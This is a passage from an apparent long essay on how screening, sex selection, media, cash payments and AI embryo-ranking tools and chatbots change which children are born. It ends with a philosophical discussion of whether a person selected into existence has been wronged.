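| Expected without testing and abortion | 19.4 | 22.7 |
| Actual | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Reduction | 29% | 45% |

Scotland's rate was also flat from 2000 to 2021, at about 9.5 per 10,000, compared with an average of 9.9 across European registries. Sebire and colleagues warn that the Scottish records miss some cases. The records contained only two thirds of the cases confirmed by genetic tests in 2019–2020.

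Denmark and Iceland have gone furthest in screening for Down's syndrome. Denmark began offering screening to all pregnant women in 2004, and the number of babies born with the condition halved by the following year. It reached a record low of 18 in 2019, according to CPH Post's *Record low numbers of children with Down Syndrome being born* (2020), though the average since 2005 was about 33. UNRIC's *Declining birth rates of children with Downs Syndrome in the Nordic countries* (2026) reports that 80–85% of pregnant women in Iceland take the test and almost all who receive a confirmed diagnosis end the pregnancy. Two or three of the roughly 4,300 babies born there each year still have Down's syndrome, which is five to seven per 10,000 and at least half the European rate. Headlines saying that Iceland has eliminated the condition are therefore wrong, and the numbers are so small that one year's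 figure means little.

Ástríður Stefánsdóttir, a medical ethicist at the University of Iceland, regards each couple's decision as private, but not the question of which tests a health service should offer. That distinction matters for any claim that these births fell through free choice, because although the Danish women decided for themselves, the births halved after the state changed what it offered them.

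### Choosing boys

Sex selection has changed more births than any other private choice. Normally, about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. From the 1980s, ultrasound scans let parents in several Asian countries learn the sex of a fetus cheaply, and many who wanted a son aborted female fetuses. In South Korea in the early 1990s, about twice as many boys as girls were born as third children, because couples with two daughters were the most likely to select for a son.

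Estimates of "missing" women differ because they count different things. Amartya Sen (1990), in *More Than 100 Million Women Are Missing*, compared the numbers of living men and women, so his figure includes girls and women who died of neglect. Chao, Gerland and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic assessment of the sex ratio at birth for all countries*, counted only births. They estimated each country's normal sex ratio at birth from past data for that country or its region, then calculated how many more girls would have been born at that ratio. They estimated that 23.1 million female births were missing between 1970 and 2017, including about 11.9 million in China and 10.6 million in India.

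At the peak in 2004, China recorded about 121 boys born for every 100 girls, which is about 13% fewer girls than normal for that number of boys. This is a very large change to result from voluntary decisions, and much of it was illegal, since China, India and South Korea all banned using scans to find out a baby's sex.

The trend has since reversed. South Korea's ratio peaked at about 116 in 1990 and was normal again by the late 2000s. China's fell to about 111 in the 2020 census, and India's national family survey of 2019–21 gave 108. *The Economist* estimated in 2025 that the number of girls missing each year worldwide had fallen from more than 1.5 million in 2000 to about 200,000. Parents' changing preferences probably contributed more than the bans, because ultrasound became cheaper and easier to obtain throughout this period. The imbalance is also not passed on genetically, so the children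 of a generation with too many men have the normal ratio unless their parents select for sex again.

### Television and telephones

The choices so far were the couples' own. Outsiders have also changed how many children people have, sometimes without intending to.

The best-known example is Brazilian television. Fertility in Brazil fell from about six children per woman in 1960 to fewer than three in 1991, without a government programme to reduce it. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) asked whether the country's evening soap operas contributed. The Globo network, which made nearly all of them, showed families much smaller than real ones, and most of its leading female characters under fifty had no children. Globo's signal reached different parts of the country in different years, so the economists could compare changes in births in areas that had just received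 it with changes in areas that did not yet have it.

A woman in an area with the Globo signal was about half a percentage point less likely to give birth in a given year, a reduction of about 5%. The effect was strongest among poorer women and those in the middle and later years of childbearing, which suggests that women stopped having children sooner instead of starting later. Any television might have lowered births by occupying couples in the evening, so La Ferrara and colleagues also looked for signs that people were copying the soap operas. They found one in children's names. In areas with Globo, about a third of yearly lists of the twenty most popular names included a main character from that year's soap operas, compared with under a tenth elsewhere.

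The design assumes that Globo did not expand first into places where fertility was about to fall anyway. La Ferrara and colleagues tested for this and found no sign of it, but a network chooses where to build its transmitters, so some doubt remains. Even if the estimate is right, a 5% reduction in fertility is a small part of a decline of more than half.

The American series *16 and Pregnant*, which began on MTV in June 2009, followed teenagers through pregnancy and early motherhood. Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, estimated that it cut teenage births by 4.3% in its first eighteen months, about a quarter of the total fall in that period. Comparing viewers with non-viewers could have been misleading, because teenagers who already wanted to avoid pregnancy might have been more likely to watch. The economists instead used MTV's popularity in each area before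 the series began to predict how many people there would watch it, then compared birth trends between areas.

Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2020) challenged this finding in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*. The method works only if areas with many MTV viewers and areas with few would have followed the same trend without the programme. They found that the trends already differed before the programme existed. The same method also produced false "effects" in those earlier years, and allowing for differences in trend between ethnic groups removed most of the result. Kearney and Levine had answered an earlier version of the critique and stood by their estimate. But the false effects are hard to explain away, and the finding is too fragile to count as an example of successful persuasion.

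A similar dispute began in June 2026 over a much larger effect. Between 2007 and early 2011, only AT&T sold the iPhone in the United States. In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) compared areas that had AT&T coverage with areas that did not. Fortune (2026) reports reductions in births of 4.5–8% among women aged 15 to 19 and 3.2–6.6% among those aged 20 to 24. Myers and Hooper attribute 33–52% of the fall in the general fertility rate to the phone's spread. Time-use surveys suggest this happened because people met in person less and had less sex.

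The demographer Jenn Dowd is unconvinced, and in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?* (2026) she warns about the appeal of simple stories. The recession that began in December 2007 is the obvious rival explanation, and it hit some areas harder than others. Myers and Hooper have one good answer to this kind of worry, which is that coverage by Verizon and Sprint, which did not yet sell the iPhone, had no similar association with births. If the true effect is even half as large as they estimate, the iPhone has reduced fertility more than any of the television programmes, though nobody designed it to affect fertility.

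### Paying for births

Governments that want more births usually offer money. From 1988 to 1997 Quebec paid parents a bonus that rose with each child and reached C$8,000 for a third. In *Subsidizing the Stork*, Kevin Milligan (2005) compared families in Quebec with similar families in the rest of Canada and estimated that births among eligible women rose by 12% on average and by 25% among those entitled to the full amount. Because most of the money went to parents who would have had the child anyway, each additional birth cost the province about C$15,000.

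Spain provides a cleaner test because its government suddenly introduced a payment and later ended it. From July 2007 parents received €2,500 for every newborn, and in 2010 the government announced that the payments would stop at the end of the year. González and Trommlerová (2023), in *Cash Transfers and Fertility*, found that births rose by about 3% after the introduction and fell by about 6% after the cancellation. Some parents had hurried to have a child before the deadline, so a count of births around that date mixes changes in timing with changes in how many children people have. Some of the extra births in Quebec may likewise have been children whom parents would otherwise have had later.

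Payments on this scale have not reversed the general decline. The Brussels Times' *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge* (2026) reports an average of 1.34 children per woman in the European Union in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001. *Europe's population crisis* (Avrahami, 2026) describes birth rates that keep falling despite cash grants and generous parental leave. Births might have fallen further without the grants.

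### The marginal child

A payment or a soap opera changes more than the number of births. The couples who respond to it differ from the couples who would have acted the same way regardless, so it also changes what kinds of families children are born into. Economists use the term "marginal child" for a child whose birth depends on the policy. If a policy prevents a share s of births, then:

change in the average = s × (average of the children still born − average of the marginal children)

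The averages can refer to income, education or anything else that differs between the two groups.

*Abortion Legalization and Child Living Circumstances* (Gruber, Levine and Staiger, 1999) studied how legalising abortion changed which children were born in the United States. Five states, including New York and California, made abortion widely available around 1970, and the Supreme Court did so for the rest in 1973. The paper compared children born in the early states with children born elsewhere between those dates. From the change in average outcomes, it estimated that the children who were not born because abortion became legal would have been about 40–50% more likely than the average child to live in poverty and 35–40% more likely to die in infancy.

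These differences are large, but few births were marginal. If legalisation prevented about 5% of births and child poverty would otherwise have been 15%, the formula gives a new rate of about 14.7%. The rate is lower because different children were born, not because any child became less poor.

In Romania the effect went in the other direction. In October 1966 the government banned almost all abortions, which had been the country's main method of birth control, and the number of children per woman rose from 1.9 to 3.7 in a single year. The ban forced women to bear children they did not want, so it isn't evidence about the effects of free choice, but it clearly shows how the composition of births can shift. *The Impact of an Abortion Ban on Socioeconomic Outcomes of Children* (Pop-Eleches, 2006) compared children born shortly before and shortly after mid-1967, when the births caused by the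 ban began. The later children went further in school and had better jobs on average.

Educated women in cities had used abortion most before it was banned. After the ban, they had many more children, so a larger share of all babies came from educated urban families. When Pop-Eleches compared children from the same kind of family, those born after the ban did worse. Looking only at the average would have suggested that the ban was good for children.

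The children whose births depended on policy came from poorer families in the United States and often from better-educated ones in Romania. Predicting how a policy will change the next generation therefore requires knowing who responds to it. In Brazil, soap operas led mainly poorer women to have fewer children, which must have raised the share of births to better-off families.

Any genetic effect of this would be tiny. Suppose births fell by 5% in the poorer half of families and stayed the same in the other half, and that parents in the poorer half averaged half an SD lower in some ability with a heritability of 0.5. The poorer half's share of births would fall from 50% to 48.7%. The parents' average would rise by 0.006 SD and the children's by half as much, about 0.05 points on an IQ scale. This is less than half of the estimate for Singapore's scheme.

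### Survivors of 1948

A population's make-up can also change depending on which babies survive. Saving a baby alters the average traits of the adult population, though it does not select among possible people.

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) began on 5 July 1948 and gave the whole population free medical care. *Tracing the Genetic Footprints of the UK National Health Service* (Martin-Bassols, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) compared people born in England and Wales just before that date with people born just after. Their mothers were already pregnant when the government announced the date, so few of them could have planned around it. In annual records, infant deaths fell by 6.5 per 1,000 births, or 17%. Weekly records from large towns showed a smaller drop of about 8%, with a sharp fall in deaths from diarrhoea.

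The researchers then compared the polygenic scores of 13,641 UK Biobank volunteers born within a year of the NHS's start date. A person's genes are fixed at conception, so the NHS could change a cohort's average score only by changing who lived to be tested. Volunteers born after that date had higher average scores for depression and chronic lung disease and lower ones for educational attainment and self-rated good health. The largest differences were 7.5% of a standard deviation. Differences were greater in districts where infant mortality had been high. Martin-Bassols and colleagues conclude that the NHS saved the most vulnerable babies, who differed genetically from the rest.

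The shift is in a plausible direction but is implausibly large. The formula for the marginal child also applies to extra survivors, and it implies that an additional 6.5 people in every 1,000 would have to score about 11.5 SD away from everyone else to move the average by 0.075 SD. Including the stillbirths prevented lowers this only to about 8.5 SD. No group of people differs from others by anywhere near that much. If the babies saved had averaged 1 SD below the others, the shift would have been less than 0.01 SD, which a study of this size could not detect.

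Something else must have produced most of the difference. Births in England and Wales were falling quickly from their post-war peak in 1947, so the mix of families having children may have been changing. Only about 5% of people invited to join UK Biobank volunteered, so who took part may also have changed. Martin-Bassols and colleagues checked both possibilities and found no jump in birth rates at the start date and no clear change in who took part, but neither check could rule out a small shift in the kinds of people they were comparing. Their comparison of siblings, which removes differences between families, included only 1,029 families. Its estimates were as large as 30% of an SD, but the margins of error were very wide and most estimates were compatible with zero. Smaller samples from two other British surveys gave similarly imprecise estimates in the same direction. The fall in infant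 deaths is therefore well supported, but the genetic effect is not.

### Why some changes were large

| Change | Size | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Thalassaemia births in Sardinia | 94% lower rate | Three to five cases a year by 2018 |
| Tay-Sachs births to Ashkenazi parents | over 90% fewer | Gene about as common as before |
| Down's syndrome births in Europe | 54% fewer than without testing | Rate nearly flat, as mothers are older |
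| Girls born in China | about 13% fewer than normal in 2004 | About 6% fewer in 2020 |
| Births in Brazilian areas with Globo | about 5% fewer | Small part of a long decline |
| Births in Spain after a €2,500 payment | about 3% more | Fell by 6% when the payment ended |

The largest changes happened where almost everyone involved wanted the same thing. Few parents want a child with Tay-Sachs disease. Attitudes to Down's syndrome vary far more, and so does the reduction in births, from nothing in Malta to 83% in Spain. Once South Koreans stopped preferring sons, the surplus of boys disappeared, although scans were still available. Better treatment for thalassaemia is having a similar but smaller effect in Cyprus.

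The tests also had to be cheap and give a clear answer. A blood test shows whether someone carries the Tay-Sachs gene, and a scan shows a fetus's sex. Polygenic embryo screening is expensive, only changes the odds of a trait, and covers traits on which parents' wishes differ. The Belgian carrier test is reliable but costs €1,500, and only a few hundred couples a year have taken it.

Even when people have a strong preference and a good test, testing affects who is born only while they keep using it. Sardinia has tested couples for more than forty years and would have to continue to maintain the effect, because the gene is still in the population. None of these programmes did much to make particular versions of genes more common among future parents, so there was little genetic change to build up over generations.

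Outside influence changed the number of births, mostly by a few per cent. The soap operas showed every viewer the same story, and the payments went to every parent on the same terms. Neither could favour one kind of child over another or tailor the message to each person, as an AI system can.

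## What part do AI systems already play in reproductive decisions?

AI systems already affect who is born. In some fertility clinics, software ranks a couple's embryos by their appearance, and the clinic transfers the highest-ranked one first. The software does not read DNA, and its makers did not design it to favour any trait in the child.

### Training on heartbeats

Embryologists have always ranked embryos by eye, and they often disagree. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* (Dirican, 2026) describes a test in which ten experienced embryologists each picked one embryo in each of 100 cases. All ten made the same choice in only half of the cases.

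The best-studied alternative is iDAScore, a program from the Swedish company Vitrolife. It works with incubators that photograph embryos as they grow. A neural network converts 128 hourly images of each embryo, from about half a day after fertilisation to almost the end of the sixth day, into a score between 1 and 9.9. An algorithm trains the network by repeatedly adjusting its numerical settings so that embryos that led to a fetal heartbeat score higher than those that did not, without anyone specifying which features matter.

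Vitrolife's data covered 115,832 embryos from 18 clinics. Only 14,644 had been transferred and had a known outcome, so the network was trained on direct evidence of success or failure for about one embryo in eight. Its scores agree closely with the features embryologists grade, which suggests that it learned to rely on much the same ones.

### The trial against embryologists

*Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of a deep learning program for selecting embryos, with 1,066 women at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. Each woman had at least two embryos to choose from. An embryologist picked one, and a computer then decided at random whether the clinic would transfer that embryo or the one with the highest iDAScore, the program's rating.

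| Outcome | Software chose | Embryologist chose |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy with a heartbeat | 46.5% | 48.2% |
| Live birth | 39.8% | 43.5% |
| Boys among the babies | 53.5% | 58.6% |
| Average time to choose | 21 seconds | 208 seconds |

The researchers wanted to show that the software was at most five percentage points worse than an embryologist at producing a pregnancy. It did 1.7 points worse in the trial, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 7.7 points worse to 4.3 points better, so they could not rule out a loss of more than five. Settling the question would take a trial of about 7,800 women. Vitrolife paid for the trial and its employees helped to design it, but the result shows no obvious bias towards its product.

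The software and the embryologist disagreed about the best embryo in 179 of 523 cases (34%). In those cases, 44.7% of the women became pregnant, so about 80 pregnancies began with an embryo that the embryologist would not have transferred first. Some of the resulting children would otherwise have been born later, and others would never have been born.

Replacing an embryologist with software seems to change who is born about as often as replacing one embryologist with another. Femtech Insider cites research in which fertility specialists disagreed about which embryo was best 34.6% of the time.

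Dirican points out that ranking embryos changes the order in which they are transferred, but not which ones are available. A couple who keep trying will eventually use every viable embryo, so software can shorten their wait for a baby but cannot raise their total chance of having one. But many couples stop once they have the children they want, and for them the order determines which embryos never become people.

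### Why the software looked better before the trial

In tests on past records, AI has usually beaten embryologists. Scientific American's *Can AI help improve the chances of a successful IVF pregnancy?* cites a 2023 review in which AI predicted pregnancy with 81.5% accuracy, compared with 51% for embryologists. *Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection* (Wygocki, Gilewicz and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap on 1,681 pairs of embryos, where the software scored 70.1% and the embryologists 67.7%. Some of the study's researchers work for the software's developer.

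One likely reason for the difference is that many tests on past records pool embryos from different women. Older women's embryos succeed less often, so any score that reflects the mother's age will predict pregnancy well in pooled data. But a clinic chooses among one woman's embryos, and her age doesn't help distinguish them. Polygenic scores are less accurate at predicting differences between siblings for a similar reason.

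### Trials and sales since 2024

In June 2026 Dirican could still find only one published randomised trial of embryo selection by deep learning, which is AI that uses large neural networks. Scientific American mentions a small 2025 trial in which AI did at least as well as the usual method, but the experts in the article still thought there was no evidence that AI gives better results.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nevertheless cleared a product for sale on 15 May 2026. Embryo Predict, from the company Alife Health, combines a score from a single image of the embryo with the patient's age, whether the egg came from a donor, and the day of development. The FDA's summary (2026) describes a randomised trial of 444 patients at seven American clinics. In one group, embryologists used the software's score but could override it. The FDA cleared Embryo Predict after finding it "substantially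 equivalent" to an older device that aided embryo selection. This does not establish that Embryo Predict leads to more births, and the FDA describes the score as an aid, "not a direct prediction of clinical pregnancy".

Two larger or stricter tests are on the way. A hospital in Brussels plans to enrol 1,325 patients, freeze all their embryos and transfer them one at a time in an order set by either iDAScore or an embryologist. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of a Fully Automated AI Tool for Embryo Ranking (PRIDE)*, the researchers will count how many transfers each pregnancy takes, a number that a better order could reduce. Epistemonikos' *Noninvasive Implantation Potential vs Morphology-Based Selection in IVF Single Blastocyst Transfer* (2026) describes a trial of software that uses DNA shed into the fluid around the embryo. The trial's main outcome is live birth.

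Some clinics already sell AI embryo selection without waiting for trials to show that it works. *AI Embryo Selection Keeps Failing Its Trials. British Clinics Sell It Anyway* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) summarises a comparison of Britain and the Netherlands by the researchers van Blarikom and Perrotta. One British group charges £995 a cycle for its own AI tool, based on its own staff's analysis of past records. Dutch insurance covers three cycles, and clinics there may not charge insured patients for unproven extras, so most are cautious about AI.

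### More boys?

A program trained only to predict which embryos will lead to a fetal heartbeat could still make some kinds of children more likely to be born, if the embryos it scores highest also differ in other traits. Sex is the easiest of these traits to check.

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Ability of an Objective and Time-Saving Blastocyst Scoring Model*, applied iDAScore to records of 6,291 embryo transfers at a hospital in Wuhan, China. Boys made up 48.2% of single babies from the lowest-scoring quarter of embryos and 61.2% of those from the highest-scoring group. This is probably because male embryos divide faster and the software gives higher scores to embryos that develop quickly. Female embryos may develop more slowly because they have to switch off one of their two X chromosomes.

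Embryologists also prefer fast-growing embryos, so the skew toward boys predates the software. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which 72% of the embryos with the best grades for appearance were male, compared with 40% of those with a lower grade. The embryologists in Wuhan chose which embryos to transfer without iDAScore, and 54.3% of all the babies were boys.

Other results are weaker or point the other way. A Japanese study of the same software, *Correlation between an annotation-free embryo scoring system based on deep learning*, found a smaller rise in the share of boys, which could have been chance. *The Effect of Assisted Reproductive Technologies on Human Sex Ratios* found an excess of males among embryos at the transfer stage, but not among those with normal chromosomes. The randomised trial was the only one of these studies in which software chose the embryos. The share of boys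 was smaller in the software group than in the group where embryologists chose, but the difference was not statistically significant. With little more than 200 births in each group, a difference of up to about nine percentage points could have arisen by chance, so the trial does not rule out a real effect in either direction.

Even the largest plausible effect would barely change the national sex ratio. If IVF accounted for 2.5% of births and 61.2% of all IVF babies were boys, the ratio would rise from 105 boys per 100 girls to about 106. By comparison, ultrasound and abortion raised China's ratio to 121.

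Ma and colleagues also compared birth weight, length of pregnancy and birth defects, and found no significant differences between high- and low-scoring embryos. Adult traits can't be compared yet because the oldest children from the trial are about six.

### Reading genes

A polygenic score is a weighted sum of a person's genetic variants. A neural network could in principle predict better by finding genes whose effects depend on one another. Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 28 traits in UK Biobank in *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*. They found small signs of such interactions, but linear models still predicted the traits better than the networks. If most genetic effects add up, a weighted sum already captures them, and larger samples improve prediction more than complex models do.

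AI has improved the interpretation of rare genetic variants. A company that sequences an embryo's whole genome will find variants that no doctor has seen before. AlphaMissense, a Google DeepMind model that Cheng and colleagues described in 2023, estimates whether a change to a single amino acid in a protein is likely to cause disease. It classified 89% of the 71 million possible changes of this kind as likely harmful or likely harmless, using cut-offs chosen so that about 90% of its labels would be correct on variants that doctors had already classified. This is a large gain in coverage, but an error rate of one in ten matters when a couple has three embryos, because a wrong label could lead them to reject a healthy one. The results also don't show whether using the model reduces the number of children born with disease.

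Software can also estimate from images whether an embryo has the normal number of chromosomes. Weill Cornell Medicine's *A Fully Automated AI-Based System for Assessing IVF Embryo Quality* describes BELA, which does this from time-lapse video and the mother's age. Programs that rank embryos may work partly by detecting abnormal chromosomes. In one series of 1,952 transfers that Dirican reviews, an automatic score predicted births, but less well among embryos that had already passed genetic tests for abnormal chromosomes.

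Other programs choose sperm for injection into the egg, and they select among far more possible people than embryo ranking does. There is little evidence that they improve results. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* cites a study of 102 couples in which slightly more eggs became usable embryos when AI chose the sperm (72% against 67%), but the difference could be due to chance. No randomised trial of AI sperm selection has yet had live birth as its main outcome.

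### Asking a chatbot

Chatbots can reach people who will never visit a fertility clinic. In 2023 Chervenak and colleagues asked ChatGPT 17 common questions about infertility and compared its answers with those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They judged 9 of its 147 factual statements (6%) to be wrong. On a standard fertility quiz, it would have scored higher than 87% of the people in an earlier international survey. Models have improved greatly since then, but the study tested only the accuracy of the chatbot's answers and did not follow anyone who took its advice.

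Chatbots did much worse when researchers asked them to judge embryos. Nicholson (2026), in *AI in Embryology*, reports a test presented at a European fertility congress in July. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok photographs of embryos from 151 transfers and asked which had led to a live birth. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.64. Most of their errors were predictions of failure for embryos that became babies. The models saw only the photograph, without the woman's age or history, which made the test harder than a consultation but a fair test of what happens when a patient uploads a picture from the clinic. A patient who believed such a prediction might give up on a viable embryo.

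### From political opinions to children

The best evidence on whether conversation with an AI system changes minds comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Most of them discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their opinion. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it in how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. The most persuasive models gave the most information in a conversation, and accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. More than a third of the change in opinion remained a month later.

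The weak effect of tailoring is mildly reassuring, since people often fear that AI will persuade by exploiting each person's vulnerabilities. But the finding may not apply to decisions about children, because a good argument for having a baby this year depends on a person's age, health, savings and partner, while an argument about housing policy is much the same for everyone.

In other respects the political results probably overstate what a chatbot could do. Participants only had to move a mark on a scale to show their view of an issue many of them had seldom thought about. Having a child takes months of action, usually by two people who have been considering it for years. Opinions also shift more easily than behaviour. The models mostly supplied information, so they would probably influence births most where people know little, for example about how quickly fertility falls with age or how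 risky a contraceptive is.

An experiment that counted births instead of opinions would have to be very large. Suppose 5% of women in a study would normally give birth in a given year, and a chatbot reduced this by a twentieth, roughly the effect of Brazil's soap operas. To detect the change reliably, researchers would need about 116,000 women in each of two groups, three times the total number of people in the political experiments. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily run that experiment. Outsiders could also look for an effect afterward if a chatbot changed its answers about contraception in one country before another, as economists did with Brazilian television.

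## Does a person selected into existence have a complaint?

A couple may choose an embryo because of a polygenic score, a clinic's software or a chatbot's advice. In each case, their child is someone who would not otherwise have lived. The argument that such a child has nothing to complain about runs as follows:

1. An act wrongs a person only if it makes that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
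2. The selected person would not otherwise have existed.
3. The selected person's life is worth living, so it is no worse for them than never existing.
4. Therefore the parents did not wrong the selected person.

Some philosophers go further:

5. An act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody.
6. Therefore, if the choice affects nobody else, selecting that person was not wrong.

Premise 5 is close to the intuition that, in Parfit's words, "what is bad must be bad for someone". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this intuition as the source of the problem.

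The argument does not rely on the fact that the child did not yet exist when the parents chose. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagined a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks and kills thousands of people. The same people would have been born if he had checked it, so he made them worse off. They have a complaint against him even though he died long before they were born. Premise 2 is false of the victims but true of a child whose parents selected an embryo.

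Suppose a couple has two embryos and will transfer only one. In one case, one embryo will develop cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs from childhood, and the other will not. In a second, one embryo has a predicted IQ about four points higher, which is roughly what screening can add. In a third, one embryo will probably become a much more placid child, easily contented and seldom objecting to anything. In each case, the predictions are reliable and the embryos are otherwise alike.

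A child with cystic fibrosis might complain that the parents ignored the test, and a child with the lower IQ might complain that they ignored the score. With temperament, the complaint is more likely to come from the child the parents did select, who might ask why they wanted a child who would give them no trouble.

Premise 3 is true of most lives with cystic fibrosis. McMahan and Savulescu cite an estimate that people with a moderately severe form have a quality of life of about 0.8, where 1 is normal, meaning that ordinary adults would give up a fifth of their life expectancy for a cure. That is a large loss, but it leaves most of the value of a life intact. Tay-Sachs disease is a harder case, and on most views a child whose life held little but pain would have a complaint. The philosopher David Heyd disagrees because he thinks nobody can meaningfully compare a life with never existing,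 so even a wretched life is not worse for the person than no life. McMahan and Savulescu think we should reject any theory that implies this.

### Harm that leaves nobody worse off

Premise 1 treats a wrong as a kind of loss. In a 1999 paper, the American philosopher Seana Shiffrin imagined a benefactor dropping a gold bar from the sky as a gift and hitting someone on the head. The gold leaves him much better off overall, but the bar has still injured him.

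Shiffrin thinks it permissible to injure an unconscious person to save him from a greater harm, but not to give him a benefit he could do without. Having a child prevents no harm to the child, since nobody suffers from never existing. Parents therefore impose the harms of life on someone who has not consented, in order to give them a benefit. This gives everyone some complaint about being born, and gives a child with cystic fibrosis a larger one. Shiffrin did not conclude that having children is always wrong, but other philosophers have argued that she should have.

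Shiffrin's paper was partly about "wrongful life" suits. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* gives the example of Jimmy, who could not have been born without his painful, untreatable condition. If harm means being worse off, Jimmy has no claim.

Harman (2004), in *Can we harm and benefit in creating?*, also holds that an act can harm people who would not have existed without it, but she does not object to parenthood in general. On her account, an act harms people if it causes them pain, disease, disability or early death. Parents who choose an embryo with cystic fibrosis over an unaffected one therefore harm their child, though they also give the child the benefit of a life worth living. In *Harming as Causing Harm*, Harman argues that this benefit cannot justify the harm, because choosing the other embryo would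 have benefited someone just as much. She calls it a hard case when a couple can have only an affected child or no child, because nobody would benefit if they had none.

The philosopher Matthew Hanser objected that Harman's reasoning goes wrong when the people already exist. In an example from Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (2024), a rescuer can save either Dylan, who would have 60 more years of happiness and six months of suffering, or Ester, who would have the same happiness without the suffering. Someone would get a long life in either case, so Harman's reasoning suggests that it would be wrong to save Dylan. Most people would find that hard to accept. Pummer answers that Dylan exists and has his own claim to rescue, while no embryo has a claim to become a person. This seems right, and it means Harman's argument must depend on a difference between saving people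 and creating them.

It is also hard to say which conditions count as harms. A surgeon who opens a patient's chest to repair the heart causes pain and injury, but few people would call the operation a harm in any sense that matters morally. Some philosophers set a threshold instead of listing conditions. Eduardo Rivera-López argues that creating a child harms the child if their quality of life falls below some normal level, and Bonnie Steinbock argues that it wrongs the child if their life lacks a "decent minimum" of the things that make lives good.

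On any of these accounts, a child has little to complain about in either IQ or temperament. An IQ of 100 instead of 104 is not a disease or a disability, and it is well above any minimum. A placid person may suffer less than most people.

### Wronged but not harmed

Another way to deny premise 1 is to say that parents can violate a child's rights without harming the child. James Woodward (1986) used the example of an airline agent who refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and everyone on board dies. The agent's refusal saved the man's life, but it still wronged him.

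An example by the philosopher Gregory Kavka makes the strongest case for rights. A couple signs a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a rich man as a slave, for $50,000. They would not have conceived this child without the contract, and the child's life, though hard, is worth living. The numbered argument implies that they have not wronged the child. Yet most people believe that everyone has a right not to be a slave, and that the couple violated it.

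David Velleman applies a similar idea to ordinary parenthood. He thinks a child has a right to "good enough circumstances" at birth, and that children do not give up this right by later being glad to be alive. On such a view, parents who could easily have had a healthy child might violate the rights of a child born with cystic fibrosis.

Parfit's main objection is that a child who is glad to exist would presumably consent to the only choice that made existence possible. We make the same assumption about an unconscious patient when a surgeon operates to save his life, although operating without consent would normally violate his rights. The objection works less well in the case of Kavka's couple, who profited from the arrangement, so some philosophers have argued that the child's complaint is about exploitation rather than a violated right.

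The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a second objection, based on a case in which the parents are themselves slaves and cannot escape. Any child they have will be born into slavery, which violates the child's rights, but it seems wrong to blame the couple for having one. Parents may also have rights over whether and with whom they have children, and a theory that gives rights to both parents and children needs a rule for which prevail.

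Rahul Kumar reached a similar conclusion in 2003 from contractualism, the theory that people wrong one another when they break principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He argued that these principles create duties between types of people, such as a parent and a child in the parent's care. Parents therefore owe reasonable care to whoever becomes their child, and they wrong that child if they ignore an easy way to avoid a serious disease. Similarly, a drunk driver may wrong a pedestrian he narrowly misses, even though the pedestrian is no worse off.

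Of these theories, Kumar's gives the placid child the strongest complaint. If parents owe their child consideration for the child's own interests, then parents who choose an embryo only because they want a quiet life seem to have neglected a duty, even if the child is content. But the wrong would lie in how the parents chose, so the child would have no complaint if they had chosen the same embryo for the child's sake.

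### The child, whoever it is

Caspar Hare accepts premise 2, that the selected person would not otherwise have existed, but denies that it settles the matter. He relies on *de dicto* betterness, the sense in which waiting is better for Clare's child, whoever that turns out to be. *Existence* reports that both Hare and Velleman hope to solve the non-identity problem by shifting attention to this kind of betterness.

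This kind of concern is natural in some jobs. A road safety officer who makes seat belts compulsory changes when people set out and which cars collide, so after a few months different people are in accidents than would otherwise have been. She has still done her job if accident victims, whoever they are, have milder injuries. On Hare's view, parents should likewise want their child to do well, and they can act on that wish before it is settled who the child will be.

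Parfit considered the idea and set it aside, because no familiar moral principle implies that an act is wrong because it is "worse for the child they have" in this sense. Pummer makes a related objection to both Hare and Kumar. Choosing the embryo with cystic fibrosis may be worse for the two possible children taken together, but the pair is not a person with a point of view, so nobody has been made worse off in the sense a complaint requires.

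Hare's view also depends on how the child is described. "The couple's child" refers to the healthy child if they choose one embryo and the sick child if they choose the other. "The person who grows from the first embryo" refers to only one possible child, and nothing has become better or worse for that child. Hare needs a reason to prefer the first description, and the parental role is the obvious candidate. This makes his view quite close to Kumar's, though Hare's is about how well the child fares and Kumar's is about whether the parents met their duty.

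A few philosophers deny premise 2 and claim that a child with different genes could have been the same person. That is very hard to believe about two embryos in the same dish.

### Reasons without a victim

An impersonal principle is consistent with premises 1 to 3 but contradicts premise 5. Parfit's Q is the simplest such principle, and it fits embryo selection exactly, because the couple will have one child whichever embryo they transfer. Under Q, choosing the embryo with cystic fibrosis makes the outcome worse.

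The difficulties begin when the outcomes being compared contain different numbers of people. If the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, then 101 billion people at a level of 1 are better than one billion people at a level of 100, because the totals are 101 billion and 100 billion. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. Someone can avoid it by accepting only Q, which is enough for choosing between two embryos but gives no guidance on whether to have another child.

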